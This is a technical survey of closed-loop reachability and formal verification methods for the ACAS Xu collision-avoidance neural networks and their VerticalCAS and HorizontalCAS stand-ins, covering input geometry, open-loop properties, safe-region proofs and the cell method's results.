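# Closed-loop reachability analysis of the ACAS Xu neural networks

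## ACAS Xu, its neural networks and the geometry of an encounter

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, part of the ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) family, the intended successor to the equipment that large airliners must carry today. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, advises aircraft to climb or descend, while the part of ACAS Xu that verification researchers study advises them to turn. Once a second, this part takes in the position and motion of the aircraft that carries it, the *ownship*, and of a nearby *intruder*, and advises the ownship to carry on, turn left or turn right. The system flew aboard Ikhana, a NASA drone, in a 2014 flight test.

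The decision logic was originally a table with a score for each advisory in each state of an encounter. Its designers modelled the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which every action in every state leads to later states with given probabilities and earns a reward or a penalty, and used dynamic programming to compute the scores. Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the table's size as 120 million states by five advisories, after thinning that made it 180 times smaller. It still takes over 2 GB, too much for the old computers that certified avionics run on. Julian and colleagues trained a single neural network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000.

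However, the network took about 50 times as long as a table lookup. With up to 30 intruders nearby, the system may need hundreds of network evaluations in the one second between advisories. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore divided the training data into 45 parts and trained a small network on each. The resulting system ran slightly faster than the table. The 45 networks in the public literature each have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give their total size as under 3 MB. Every hidden neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The networks come from an early prototype, so neither a proof of safety nor a collision found with them applies to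 the version of ACAS Xu that regulators might certify.

### Inputs, advisories and the choice of network

Seven quantities describe an encounter. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the ranges below, which come from the training of the original networks.

| Input | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
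| $\theta$ | bearing of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
| $\psi$ | heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
| $v_{\text{own}}$ | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| $v_{\text{int}}$ | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| $\tau$ | time to loss of vertical separation | nine values, 0 to 100 s |
| $a_{\text{prev}}$ | previous advisory | one of five |

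Angles are measured counter-clockwise, so a positive bearing means the intruder is on the left. The distance limit is ten nautical miles, and beyond it the advisory is always clear of conflict.

The five advisories are clear of conflict (COC), weak left and weak right (WL, WR), and strong left and strong right (SL, SR). A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. Most closed-loop studies model COC as straight flight, with a turn rate of zero, although a real operator may turn freely under COC.

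Each network takes five of the seven inputs. The other two, $a_{\text{prev}}$ and $\tau$, determine which network runs. There are five possible previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds), so there are 45 networks. Katz and colleagues write $N_{x,y}$ for the network for the $x$-th previous advisory, in the order COC, WL, WR, SL, SR, and the $y$-th value of $\tau$. For example, $N_{2,3}$ is the network for a previous weak left and $\tau = 5$. If the two aircraft stay at the same altitude, $\tau$ is always zero and only five networks run.

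Each network outputs five scores, one per advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The two compression papers use the opposite sign from the later work, so in them the highest score is chosen. The system takes the previous advisory into account to keep its advice consistent. Near the boundary between two advisories, a controller without memory could switch between them every second, and the designers penalised such reversals when they built the table.

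### The motion of the aircraft and the conversion to network inputs

Nearly all the closed-loop studies treat each aircraft as a Dubins aircraft: a point that moves in a plane at constant speed and whose only control is its turn rate. With position $(x, y)$, heading $\chi$, speed $v$ and turn rate $u$,

$$\dot x = v\cos\chi, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\chi, \qquad \dot\chi = u.$$

The ownship turns at the rate the advisory prescribes, which is $0$, $\pm 1.5$ or $\pm 3$ degrees per second, with left turns positive. In the simplest studies the intruder flies straight, so its $u$ is zero.

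The equations describe positions on a map, but the networks take a distance and two angles. The conversion is

$$\rho = \sqrt{(x_{\text{int}}-x_{\text{own}})^2 + (y_{\text{int}}-y_{\text{own}})^2},$$

$$\theta = 2\arctan\!\left(\frac{y_{\text{int}}-y_{\text{own}}}{x_{\text{int}}-x_{\text{own}}+\rho}\right) - \chi_{\text{own}}, \qquad \psi = \chi_{\text{int}} - \chi_{\text{own}}.$$

This form of $\theta$ comes from *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues. Unlike the more familiar arctangent of $\Delta y/\Delta x$, the half-angle form distinguishes an intruder to the north-east from one to the south-west. If the subtraction takes $\theta$ or $\psi$ outside the range from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, adding or subtracting $2\pi$ brings it back.

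### One control cycle

In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023), the controller runs once per second, and the aircraft holds the resulting command for the next second.

In an example encounter, the ownship is at the origin, flying along the $x$ axis at 200 ft/s. The intruder is 10,000 ft directly ahead at the same altitude, flying toward the ownship at 185 ft/s. The conversion gives $\rho = 10{,}000$, $\theta = 0$ and $\psi = \pi$. There has been no earlier alert, so the previous advisory is COC. This and $\tau = 0$ select the network $N_{1,1}$. The software scales the five remaining inputs to a standard range, runs the network and picks the advisory with the lowest of the five scores.

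Suppose it is the score for strong left. The ownship now turns at 3 degrees per second for one second. This takes it 200 ft further along and 5 ft to the left, and leaves it pointing 3 degrees left of its original heading. Meanwhile, the intruder has flown 185 ft towards it. The new inputs are $\rho \approx 9{,}615$ ft, $\theta \approx -3.03$ degrees (the intruder is now slightly to the right of the nose) and $\psi = 177$ degrees. The previous advisory is now strong left, so the cycle repeats with network $N_{4,1}$, which has different weights and may score the same geometry differently.

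Studies differ on the delay between sampling the state and applying the command. The description above assumes no delay. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) allows for computing time, so a command based on the state at the start of one period applies only from the start of the next.

### Near mid-air collisions, and properties of a single network

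The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time. The intruder must therefore stay out of a flat cylinder around the ownship. In a two-dimensional model, the vertical condition becomes $\tau = 0$, and the cylinder reduces to a circle with a radius of 500 ft.

In simulation, the networks do about as well as the table. Julian and colleagues ran 10 million encounters with varied geometries and sensor noise, and found an NMAC probability of $1.451\times10^{-4}$ with the final networks and $1.472\times10^{-4}$ with the table. But the inputs are continuous, so even 10 million samples leave some untested. Julian and colleagues therefore recommended formal methods, which cover every input in a region at once.

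The earliest formal work on these networks concerned *open-loop properties*. An open-loop property states that, for every input in a given region, a single run of one network produces an output that satisfies a given condition. Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties and checked them with Reluplex, which extends the simplex method from linear programming to ReLU networks. The problem is NP-complete, and some of the checks took days. The ten properties have since become the field's standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) still lists them, now as 186 separate instances with a limit of 116 seconds each.

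It is worth looking at one of them closely. Property $\phi_3$ is the statement that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, COC does not have the lowest score. In other words, the network advises some turn. Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 networks on which they tested it. The exact region is

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960.$$

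These aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 ft/s or more, so they cover the 1,800 ft between them in less than a second. In a full second of strong turning, an ownship at these speeds moves between 26 and 31 ft sideways. If the two are at the same altitude, every state in the region ends in an NMAC whatever the network advises, even though the proof of the property is correct. Property $\phi_5$ is odder still, because it applies when the NMAC has already happened. It requires a strong right turn when the intruder is approaching from the left at a distance of 250 to 400 ft, with $\tau = 0$.

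The properties still have some value. A violation of $\phi_8$ exposed an input on which one network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain that network. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks", which seems right.

### Why the sequence of advisories matters

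The head-on encounter described above suggests that choosing regions further out, where there is still time to turn, would not repair the open-loop approach. The encounter uses speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s, which Julian and Kochenderfer fixed for HorizontalCAS, an open-source stand-in for ACAS Xu.

The gap of 10,000 ft closes at 385 ft/s, so if nobody turns the aircraft meet after about 26 seconds. In a steady turn at angular rate $\omega$ the ownship flies a circle of radius

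$$r = \frac{v_{\text{own}}}{\omega} = \frac{200}{3\pi/180} \approx 3{,}820 \text{ ft},$$

and after $t$ seconds it has moved sideways by $r(1-\cos\omega t)$. Setting this equal to 500 ft gives $t \approx 9.9$ seconds. For a weak turn the radius doubles and the time rises to about 14 seconds.

A turn moves the aircraft sideways slowly at first. Five seconds of strong turning move it 130 ft, and the next five move it another 380 ft, because by then it is already pointing well away from its old line. The ownship can wait until the intruder is about 3,800 ft away, about ten seconds before they would meet, but from then on it has to turn the same way without a break.

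If the advisories alternate every second between strong left and strong right, each pair turns the nose 3 degrees to the left and back, and moves the aircraft about 10 ft sideways. After 26 seconds the aircraft has moved 136 ft sideways, and the intruder passes well inside the NMAC circle. A steady strong left would have moved it about 3,000 ft in the same time. The sequence left, right, right, left gives a net sideways displacement of exactly zero.

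Every advisory in the alternating sequence is a turn, so the network satisfies the condition in $\phi_3$, that it must not advise COC, at all 26 steps, and the encounter still ends in an NMAC. A stricter condition could require a left turn throughout some region, but a right turn would have worked equally well. A network that advises left in one half of the region and right in the other may also be safe, depending on whether the aircraft, after starting to turn one way, crosses into the other half.

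The original networks are unlikely to simply alternate between advisories because their outputs depend on the previous advisory. Katz and colleagues found a bias towards repeating the last advisory strong enough that 35 networks violated $\phi_2$, which requires that COC never be the *worst* option against a distant and much slower intruder. Bak and Tran later found collisions with the original networks, so this bias does not make every sequence of advisories safe.

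### Reachable sets, and what a proof amounts to

The alternative is to analyse the *closed loop*, the networks and the aircraft motion together, each feeding the other over repeated cycles. Write $s$ for everything that determines the future: both positions, headings and speeds, together with $\tau$ and the previous advisory. One control cycle is then a function $F$ that takes the state now to the state a second later. From a set $R_0$ of starting states one gets

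$$R_{k+1} = F(R_k), \qquad R = R_0 \cup R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots$$

$R$ is the *reachable set*, and the system is safe if $R$ contains no NMAC. When the intruder may manoeuvre or the pilot may respond imprecisely, $F$ returns a set of possible next states for each $s$, and the rest of the definition is unchanged.

It is usually impossible to compute $R$ exactly, so one computes an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If this set contains no NMACs, neither does $R$, and the system is safe. If it does contain an NMAC, the result is inconclusive, because that state may be unreachable. By contrast, an NMAC in a faithful simulation is a real counterexample for the model, but even a million runs without one don't prove that the encounters between those simulated are safe.

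In this literature, a *sound* method never calls an unsafe system safe, and a *complete* method always ends in a proof or a real counterexample. A method that relies on over-approximation can be sound but is generally not complete, because it may produce neither a proof nor a real counterexample.

Soundness is relative to the model and to assumptions about arithmetic and timing. The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete in theory, but its implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues say that their checks on rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Timing matters more for the closed loop. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier method for examining the aircraft only at discrete instants. At a closing speed of 2,000 ft/s, the intruder crosses the 1,000 ft width of the NMAC circle in half a second, so an analysis that checks positions once a second can miss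 a collision.

### Three obstacles

Running an open-loop tool once per simulated second is not enough for a closed-loop proof, because of three features of ACAS Xu. Much of the difference between the later methods is in how they handle these features.

Many tools for neural network control assume one network in the loop, but in ACAS Xu the output of one network determines which network runs next. The analysis must therefore store the previous advisory with each set of aircraft positions, along with $\tau$ if the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call this switching the largest novelty and challenge of the system.

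**Nonlinear geometry.** The motion itself is less of a problem than it looks. While the turn rate $u$ is constant, one can replace the heading by the two components of velocity, and the equations become linear:

$$\dot v_x = -u\,v_y, \qquad \dot v_y = u\,v_x.$$

A linear system maps a flat-sided region of states exactly to another flat-sided region. The square root and arctangent that compute the network's inputs bend those flat sides, so the analysis has to enclose the bent region in a simpler, larger one. Julian and Kochenderfer found the bounds in polar coordinates so loose that they trained new networks on Cartesian inputs, but this does not help verify the original networks. The angles also jump at $\pm\pi$. A head-on intruder has $\psi = \pi$, so even slight uncertainty about its heading produces a set of states with one part near $\pi$ and the other near $-\pi$, which the analysis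 must split in two.

For a single state the network gives a single advisory, but a set of states may straddle a boundary, with strong left chosen in one part and strong right in another. The analysis then has to branch and follow both. In the worst case all five advisories are possible at every one-second step, which makes $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, sequences after ten seconds and about $10^{18}$ over the 26 seconds of the head-on encounter. One option is to split the set along the boundary and apply to each piece its own advisory, which is precise but increases the number of pieces. A simpler option is to apply every advisory that occurs in the set to the whole set, as Julian and Kochenderfer do with the small cells of their grid. However, this adds states that no aircraft could reach, and when some of those cross another boundary in the next cycle, the analysis must also follow advisories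 that the networks would never have issued.

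## The first closed-loop proofs, on smaller stand-in networks (2019)

Researchers at Stanford University and the University of Michigan produced the first closed-loop results in 2019. Parts of ACAS X were not public at the time, so they built two open-source stand-ins. *VerticalCAS* is loosely modeled on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, and *HorizontalCAS* on an early version of ACAS Xu. For each, they computed a table of scores from a simplified Markov decision process and trained small networks to reproduce it. Every proof in this section concerns networks of this kind and does not apply to the original 45 ACAS Xu networks.

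Most of the early work used VerticalCAS, because climbing and descending are easier to analyse than turning. In VerticalCAS, $\tau$ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal rather than vertical separation, and from then on they must be at least 100 ft apart in altitude. The other inputs are the intruder's altitude $h$ relative to the ownship, the two aircraft's vertical rates and the previous advisory. Besides COC there are eight advisories: do not climb, do not descend, climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more, and four strengthened versions of the climb and descend advisories, with targets of 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min and harder acceleration.

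### Safe regions for single advisories

A closed-loop proof can avoid following the loop second by second if there is a condition on single advisories that keeps the aircraft apart when it is met every second. An open-loop tool can then check whether each network always meets the condition. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues used this approach in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They started from regions that co-author Jean-Baptiste Jeannin had derived with others in 2017 for the ACAS X tables.

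Suppose the ownship follows a single advisory for the rest of the encounter. It accelerates until it reaches the advised vertical rate and then holds that rate. For a climb with target rate $v_{\text{lo}}$ and acceleration $a$, starting from a vertical rate $v_O$, the height gained after $t$ seconds is

$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} v_O t + \tfrac{a}{2}t^2 & \text{if } t < \dfrac{v_{\text{lo}}-v_O}{a},\\[2mm] v_{\text{lo}}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{\text{lo}}-v_O)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

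For example, an ownship in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) and accelerates at a quarter of $g$ (about 8 ft/s²). It reaches the target rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 100 ft after about 5.6 seconds. If the intruder is flying level at the same altitude, the climb avoids it if $\tau$ exceeds 5.6 seconds. The advisory's *safe region* is the set of all intruder positions that the ownship avoids by following the advisory. The networks do not receive the closing speed, so the region has to allow for the worst case, in which the aircraft never regain horizontal separation.

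This requirement is too strict because the system can revise its advice every second, so Julian and colleagues used a looser one. An advisory is *safeable* if, after the pilot has followed it for one second in the worst permitted way, either the strongest reversal or the strongest strengthening still avoids the intruder. The proof would then go by induction. If the encounter starts in a state where a safeable advisory exists and the network issues one, a safeable advisory will exist again a second later, and so on until the encounter ends. It would then be enough to show that no network issues an unsafeable advisory in a state where a safeable one exists.

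Julian and colleagues used the verifier Reluplex, which accepts only linear constraints, but the boundaries of these regions are partly parabolas. They replaced the curves with line segments, split the ownship's vertical rates into 100 ranges of 2 ft/s, and cut each region into thin slices of $\tau$. This gave 42,032 queries on nine networks, one network for each previous advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons.

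Reluplex took 11 hours on nine threads and found a violation in 3,957 of the queries, or 9.4 per cent, so there was no proof. These violations are unsafeable advisories, not simulated collisions. In 2,605 of them, about two thirds, the network advised COC. Some of these are plainly network errors, in which the ownship received no alert even though the intruder was close in altitude and a collision was imminent.

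Other violations come from the condition itself. In the example of the level ownship, a climb gains 161 ft in 8 seconds. With $\tau = 8$, a climb clears any intruder up to 61 ft above the ownship, and a descent clears any intruder up to 61 ft below it. Inside this band, either advisory works. The band narrows as $\tau$ falls. At 5.6 seconds it shrinks to a single point, and below 5.6 seconds neither advisory works. The network has to switch from climbing to descending within the band, so at 5.6 seconds it has to switch exactly at that point. A trained network will nearly always switch slightly above or below it. Finer line segments do not help. Julian and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with segments between 0.125 and 2 seconds long, and found the same 1,476 violations every time.

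They proposed requiring good advice only in states where at least two advisories are safeable. This removes the impossible requirement, but a proof would then also have to show that no encounter reaches the excluded states.

### Safe regions without a time limit

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) gave the same idea a more rigorous logical basis. They began with a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies the permitted actions in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule stays safe for unlimited time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that alternate between discrete decisions and continuous motion. For VerticalCAS, they took the envelope from Jeannin's earlier work.

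Let $\zeta_s(s)$ mean that the state $s$ is one that the envelope's proof covers, and $\zeta_c(s,a)$ that the envelope permits advisory $a$ there. A network $N$ inherits the proof if there is no state with

$$\zeta_s(s) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\zeta_c\big(s, N(s)\big).$$

This is an open-loop property, but its constraints are again nonlinear. Teuber and colleagues first approximate them with linear constraints and pass the result to a standard network verifier. When the verifier finds a violation, it also returns the surrounding region in which every ReLU stays either on or off. The network is a single linear function in that region, so a solver can test the exact nonlinear constraints there with only a few variables. This makes the method complete. One of their two proofs succeeded only because the exact test discarded violations that the linear approximation had introduced, and Teuber and colleagues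 conclude that the 2019 approach could not have produced that proof.

They analysed eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory other than COC. The networks were the same size as in 2019, and the analysis covered intruders in level flight with $\tau$ between 6 and 40 seconds. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, in 21 and 17 minutes. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate violating regions each. In one failure, the system switches from advising a climb at 1,500 ft/min to advising a descent at 1,500 ft/min, and an NMAC follows six seconds later.

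The two positive results fall short of showing that VerticalCAS is safe in these cases. Following the earlier work on the envelope, Teuber and colleagues ignored COC advisories, which made up most of the violations found in 2019, so a network can pass the check even if it fails to alert when it should. Each result also covers only one network. A descend advisory may follow "do not climb", and one of the six networks that failed then makes the next decision. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search also found violations for the two networks that had passed.

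### An exact search over a few seconds

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, kept the loop and analysed it exactly, but only for a fixed number of steps. They expressed the networks and the aircraft motion as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU fits this form well. If its weighted input $x$ lies between known bounds $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $y$ satisfies

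$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge x,\qquad y \le u\,\delta,\qquad y \le x - l(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is 0 or 1. With $\delta = 1$ the constraints force $y = x$, and with $\delta = 0$ they force $y = 0$. Further constraints tie the state at each second to the next. A solver then either finds a complete trajectory into the unsafe region or shows that there isn't one. Nothing in this is an over-approximation, so a trajectory that the solver finds is real for the model, up to rounding error.

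VerticalCAS allows the pilot a range of accelerations in response to an advisory, but a program that branches on the pilot's choice can handle only finitely many. Akintunde and colleagues therefore let the pilot choose among three, for instance $g/4$, $7g/24$ and $g/3$, so the analysis covers every starting state in the given set but only a sample of the pilot's responses. Their faster version uses a separate program for each sequence of choices, so $k$ seconds require $3^k$ programs.

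The VerticalCAS networks tested have five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The intruder starts 129 to 133 ft below a descending ownship, with $\tau = 25$. If the ownship is descending at 19.5 ft/s, the aircraft are more than 100 ft apart in altitude at each of the six seconds tested. At 22.5 ft/s, the gap in one trajectory is only 97.7 ft after three seconds. The network advises a climb every time in that trajectory, but the pilot accelerates at only $g/4$. With the same advisories and an acceleration of $g/3$, the gap would have stayed above 105 ft. Neither case is an NMAC, because 22 seconds remain before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In the tests where the gap closed further, the ownship later recovered.

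Running time severely limits this approach. For the slowest descent, the proof took 146 seconds for five steps and 797 seconds for six, with eight processes in parallel. After six steps $\tau$ is still 19 seconds, so the analysis stops long before a collision could happen. Akintunde and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this type, whether it eventually reaches a given condition, because such a system can simulate any computer program. Proofs over unlimited time are still possible for particular systems, but any method for finding them will fail to give an answer for some systems.

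### The cell method

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced the method that did produce complete closed-loop proofs that year. The method is less exact but much more scalable, and it analyses the networks and the aircraft motion separately. Julian and Kochenderfer applied it to larger VerticalCAS networks and to HorizontalCAS later in 2019.

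The method first analyzes the networks by dividing the state space into small boxes, or *cells*. For each cell $c$ and each network, a verifier checks whether each advisory can have the best score anywhere in the cell. The results give a set $A_c$ of possible advisories. The rest of the analysis uses these sets instead of the networks, and assumes that any advisory in $A_c$ may come from any point in $c$.

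In principle any open-loop tool can do this. On a toy problem with 341,523 cells, Julian and Kochenderfer compared two verifiers, Reluplex and ReluVal, and a simple test of 100 random points per cell. Reluplex took 57,360 seconds and ReluVal took 73. ReluVal bounds each neuron with linear expressions in the inputs and splits the region when the bounds are too loose, so it is fast on small regions. The random test took 173 seconds and missed an advisory in one cell. A single missed advisory invalidates a proof, because the reachable set would omit everything that could follow from it.

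The analysis of the motion works on whole cells. Write $R_{c,a}$ for a region that contains every state the aircraft can be in one second later, if they start anywhere in $c$ and the ownship follows advisory $a$. The next set of cells is then

$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} \;=\; E \;\cup \bigcup_{c \in \mathcal{R}_t}\; \bigcup_{a \in A_c} \{\, c' : c' \cap R_{c,a} \neq \emptyset \,\}.$$

Each step takes every cell in the current set and every advisory possible there, moves the aircraft forward by one second, and keeps every cell that the result touches. Each cell also carries its value of $\tau$ and its previous advisory, which determine the network that applies next. The set $E$ contains the cells at the edge of the sensing range, where a new intruder may appear at any time. The calculation starts with all cells at the largest value of $\tau$ and repeats until $\mathcal{R}_t$ contains an NMAC cell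 or stops changing.

A single step in VerticalCAS shows what the rounding does. Suppose a cell covers intruders 500 to 510 ft above the ownship and ownship vertical rates from $-10$ to $-8$ ft/s, and the only possible advisory is to descend at 1,500 ft/min. The pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s². For an intruder in level flight, the state after one second is

$$h' = h - \dot h_{\text{own}} - \tfrac12 \ddot h_{\text{own}}, \qquad \dot h_{\text{own}}' = \dot h_{\text{own}} + \ddot h_{\text{own}}.$$

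This puts $h'$ between 514.1 and 526.1 ft, and the vertical rate between $-22.2$ and $-20.2$ ft/s. The acceleration cancels out of $2h' + \dot h_{\text{own}}'$, which links the two quantities, and Julian and Kochenderfer use this link to trim the corners of the box. On a grid with cells of 10 ft by 2 ft/s, the trimmed region touches four cells, which together cover 510 to 530 ft and $-24$ to $-20$ ft/s. All four join the next set, which therefore includes an intruder at 511 ft, although no encounter from the original cell could produce one.

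The motion in HorizontalCAS is harder to bound, because the frame of reference turns with the ownship. For an intruder at $(x, y)$ with relative heading $\psi$ that flies straight, and an ownship that turns at rate $u$, the relative position after one second is

$$x' = x + v_{\text{int}}\cos\psi - v_{\text{own}}\frac{\sin u}{u}, \qquad y' = y + v_{\text{int}}\sin\psi - v_{\text{own}}\frac{1-\cos u}{u},$$

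and one then rotates the result by $-u$ to match the ownship's new heading. Julian and Kochenderfer bound each term on its own, add up the bounds, and enclose the rotated result in another box. Every one of these operations adds some slack.

### Why a steady state is a proof and an NMAC cell is not

Suppose that $\tau$ has reached zero. It stays at zero in this model, so the same rule turns each set into the next from then on. Call the rule $\hat F$. If at some point $\mathcal{R}_{t+1} = \mathcal{R}_t$, then

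$$\mathcal{R}_{t+2} = \hat F(\mathcal{R}_{t+1}) = \hat F(\mathcal{R}_t) = \mathcal{R}_{t+1},$$

and the same holds for every later step. The set has reached a *fixed point*. If it contains no NMAC cell, then no later set does either, and since each set contains every state that the real loop can be in at that time, the real loop never reaches an NMAC. A finite calculation has covered an unlimited time. (This holds at the one-second steps of the model. Whether it also holds between them is an objection that later work took up.)

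Continuing past $\tau = 0$ matters because the danger begins then, when the aircraft lose separation in one direction, and an intruder that flies alongside the ownship may stay there for minutes. Julian and Kochenderfer stopped at $\tau = 0$ in the first VerticalCAS study, and only the later runs continue to a steady state.

The sequence of sets may enter a cycle instead of converging to a single set. The same argument then works as long as no set in the cycle contains an NMAC cell. Because there are finitely many cells, there are finitely many possible sets, so the sequence must eventually repeat, though it may not do so within a practical time. The sets converged in all of Julian and Kochenderfer's collision avoidance experiments.

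An NMAC cell in the reachable set does not prove that an NMAC can occur, because the set is an over-approximation. A chain of cells leads to that cell, and each step from one cell to the next is possible for *some* aircraft. But one step may enter a cell at a different point from where the next step starts. To follow the whole chain, an aircraft might have to jump sideways within a cell every second, or receive an advisory that the network issues only in the opposite corner of the cell.

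The toy problem gives some idea of how conservative the method is. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get over a hill, with disturbances to its motor. The cell method proved that the car always gets over the hill if the disturbance is at most 0.25, on a scale where full throttle is 1. In 10,000 simulations with the disturbance always working against the motor, the car succeeded for anything below 0.5. Simulations can only suggest the true limit, but the method seems to have proved success for about half the range of disturbances the car can handle.

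### The baseline runs

The table gives the runs under the simplest assumptions about the pilot and the sensors.

| | VerticalCAS, first study | VerticalCAS, second study | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 9 | 40 |
| Hidden layers | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 of 25 neurons | 5 of 25 neurons |
| Cells | 3.65 million, counting each previous advisory separately | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Verifier | Reluplex | ReluVal | ReluVal |
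| Queries | 32.8 million | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| CPU-hours for the queries | 175 | 5.54 | 227 |
| Steady state | not computed | 29 s after $\tau = 0$ | 115 s after $\tau = 0$ |
| Proved separation | over 100 ft, at $\tau = 0$ | 390 ft at $\tau = 0$, 530 ft in the steady state | 1,046 ft |

In both runs of the second study, the final set contains no NMAC cell, so both systems are safe under the model's assumptions. The HorizontalCAS result leaves a fair margin over the 500 ft NMAC threshold.

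Most of the computing time comes from the number of queries. HorizontalCAS has five advisories and 40 networks, which makes 200 queries for each of the 74.1 million cells. The toy car needed only a third of a million cells. HorizontalCAS needs so many because its state has three continuous dimensions, and the relative heading alone takes 360 segments of one degree. Julian and Kochenderfer made the cells smaller near the NMAC region and in the areas leading to it, and larger elsewhere. The queries concern only the networks, so one can try a different pilot by keeping all the sets $A_c$ and repeating only the calculation of the motion, which took a couple of seconds for the toy car.

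Julian and Kochenderfer also asked how close an intruder may be before the system first reacts to it, as might happen if the ownship is busy avoiding a third aircraft. They removed from the starting set all intruder positions except those with

$$(x - v_{\text{own}}t)^2 + y^2 > (v_{\text{own}}t + d)^2,$$

where $d$ is 2,000 ft. This leaves only intruders outside a circle that extends 2,000 ft behind the ownship and, for $t = 24$ seconds, 11,600 ft ahead of it. The method proved that HorizontalCAS avoids all of them. With $t = 20$, the circle extends only 10,000 ft ahead, and the reachable set included an NMAC. For comparison, in a head-on encounter at these speeds a steady strong turn is enough from about 3,800 ft. Part of the difference is over-approximation, but the proof also has to cover intruders from every other direction and whatever sequence of advisories the networks issue.

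### What the proofs assume

The baseline assumes a very precise pilot. In HorizontalCAS, the ownship flies exactly straight under COC and otherwise turns at exactly the advised rate, with strong turns at 3.5 degrees per second instead of the usual 3. The intruder flies straight. Further runs covered sensor errors and pilots who respond late or turn imprecisely, with mixed results.

The speeds matter more for any comparison with ACAS Xu. The HorizontalCAS proof holds only for speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s, a single point in the range that the original networks accept, and its networks need only three inputs. The cell method could in principle treat the speeds as two more dimensions, but dividing each into just ten ranges would produce 7.4 billion cells. Verifying them would take 22,700 CPU-hours if each query took as long as before. Queries would also take longer, because the original networks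 are larger, with 300 hidden neurons each compared with 125 in HorizontalCAS.

The stand-in networks also differ from the originals in taking Cartesian inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer could make this change only because they could retrain the networks to suit their analysis.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) still use both stand-ins in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, though they note that the state spaces in the full specifications of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu are up to four orders of magnitude larger than these tables. They address the unreliability of the networks without reachability analysis. They compare the network with the table at every grid point, store the points where the two disagree in a small lookup table, and consult the lookup table before the network. In the configurations they recommend, the network alone is right for at least 97 per cent of the data, and the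 network and lookup table together are right at all grid points.

This guarantees that the controller reproduces the original table at the grid points, but not between them, and it does not show that the table itself keeps aircraft apart. The cell method checks what happens to the aircraft without comparing the network to the table, so a network that disagrees with the table in some places can still pass. The HorizontalCAS networks matched the table's advisory 97.9 per cent of the time and the VerticalCAS networks 94.9 per cent, and both passed.

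### Why equal speeds defeated the method

Julian and Kochenderfer chose 185 ft/s for the intruder because they could not prove safety in initial studies with both aircraft at the same speed. Over-approximation in those studies let the intruder come closer than it really could.

The heading cells show how this can happen. Suppose the intruder's relative heading is between 10 and 11 degrees, and the ownship makes a weak left turn of 1.5 degrees. The relative heading is now between 8.5 and 9.5 degrees, which overlaps two cells, so the analysis continues with everything from 8 to 10 degrees. The extra half degree on each side has the same effect as an intruder that can steer slightly. A strong turn of 3.5 degrees has the same result, and rounding positions can also bring the intruder closer. Although the intruder in the model flies straight, the one in the computed set can follow the ownship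 through its turns.

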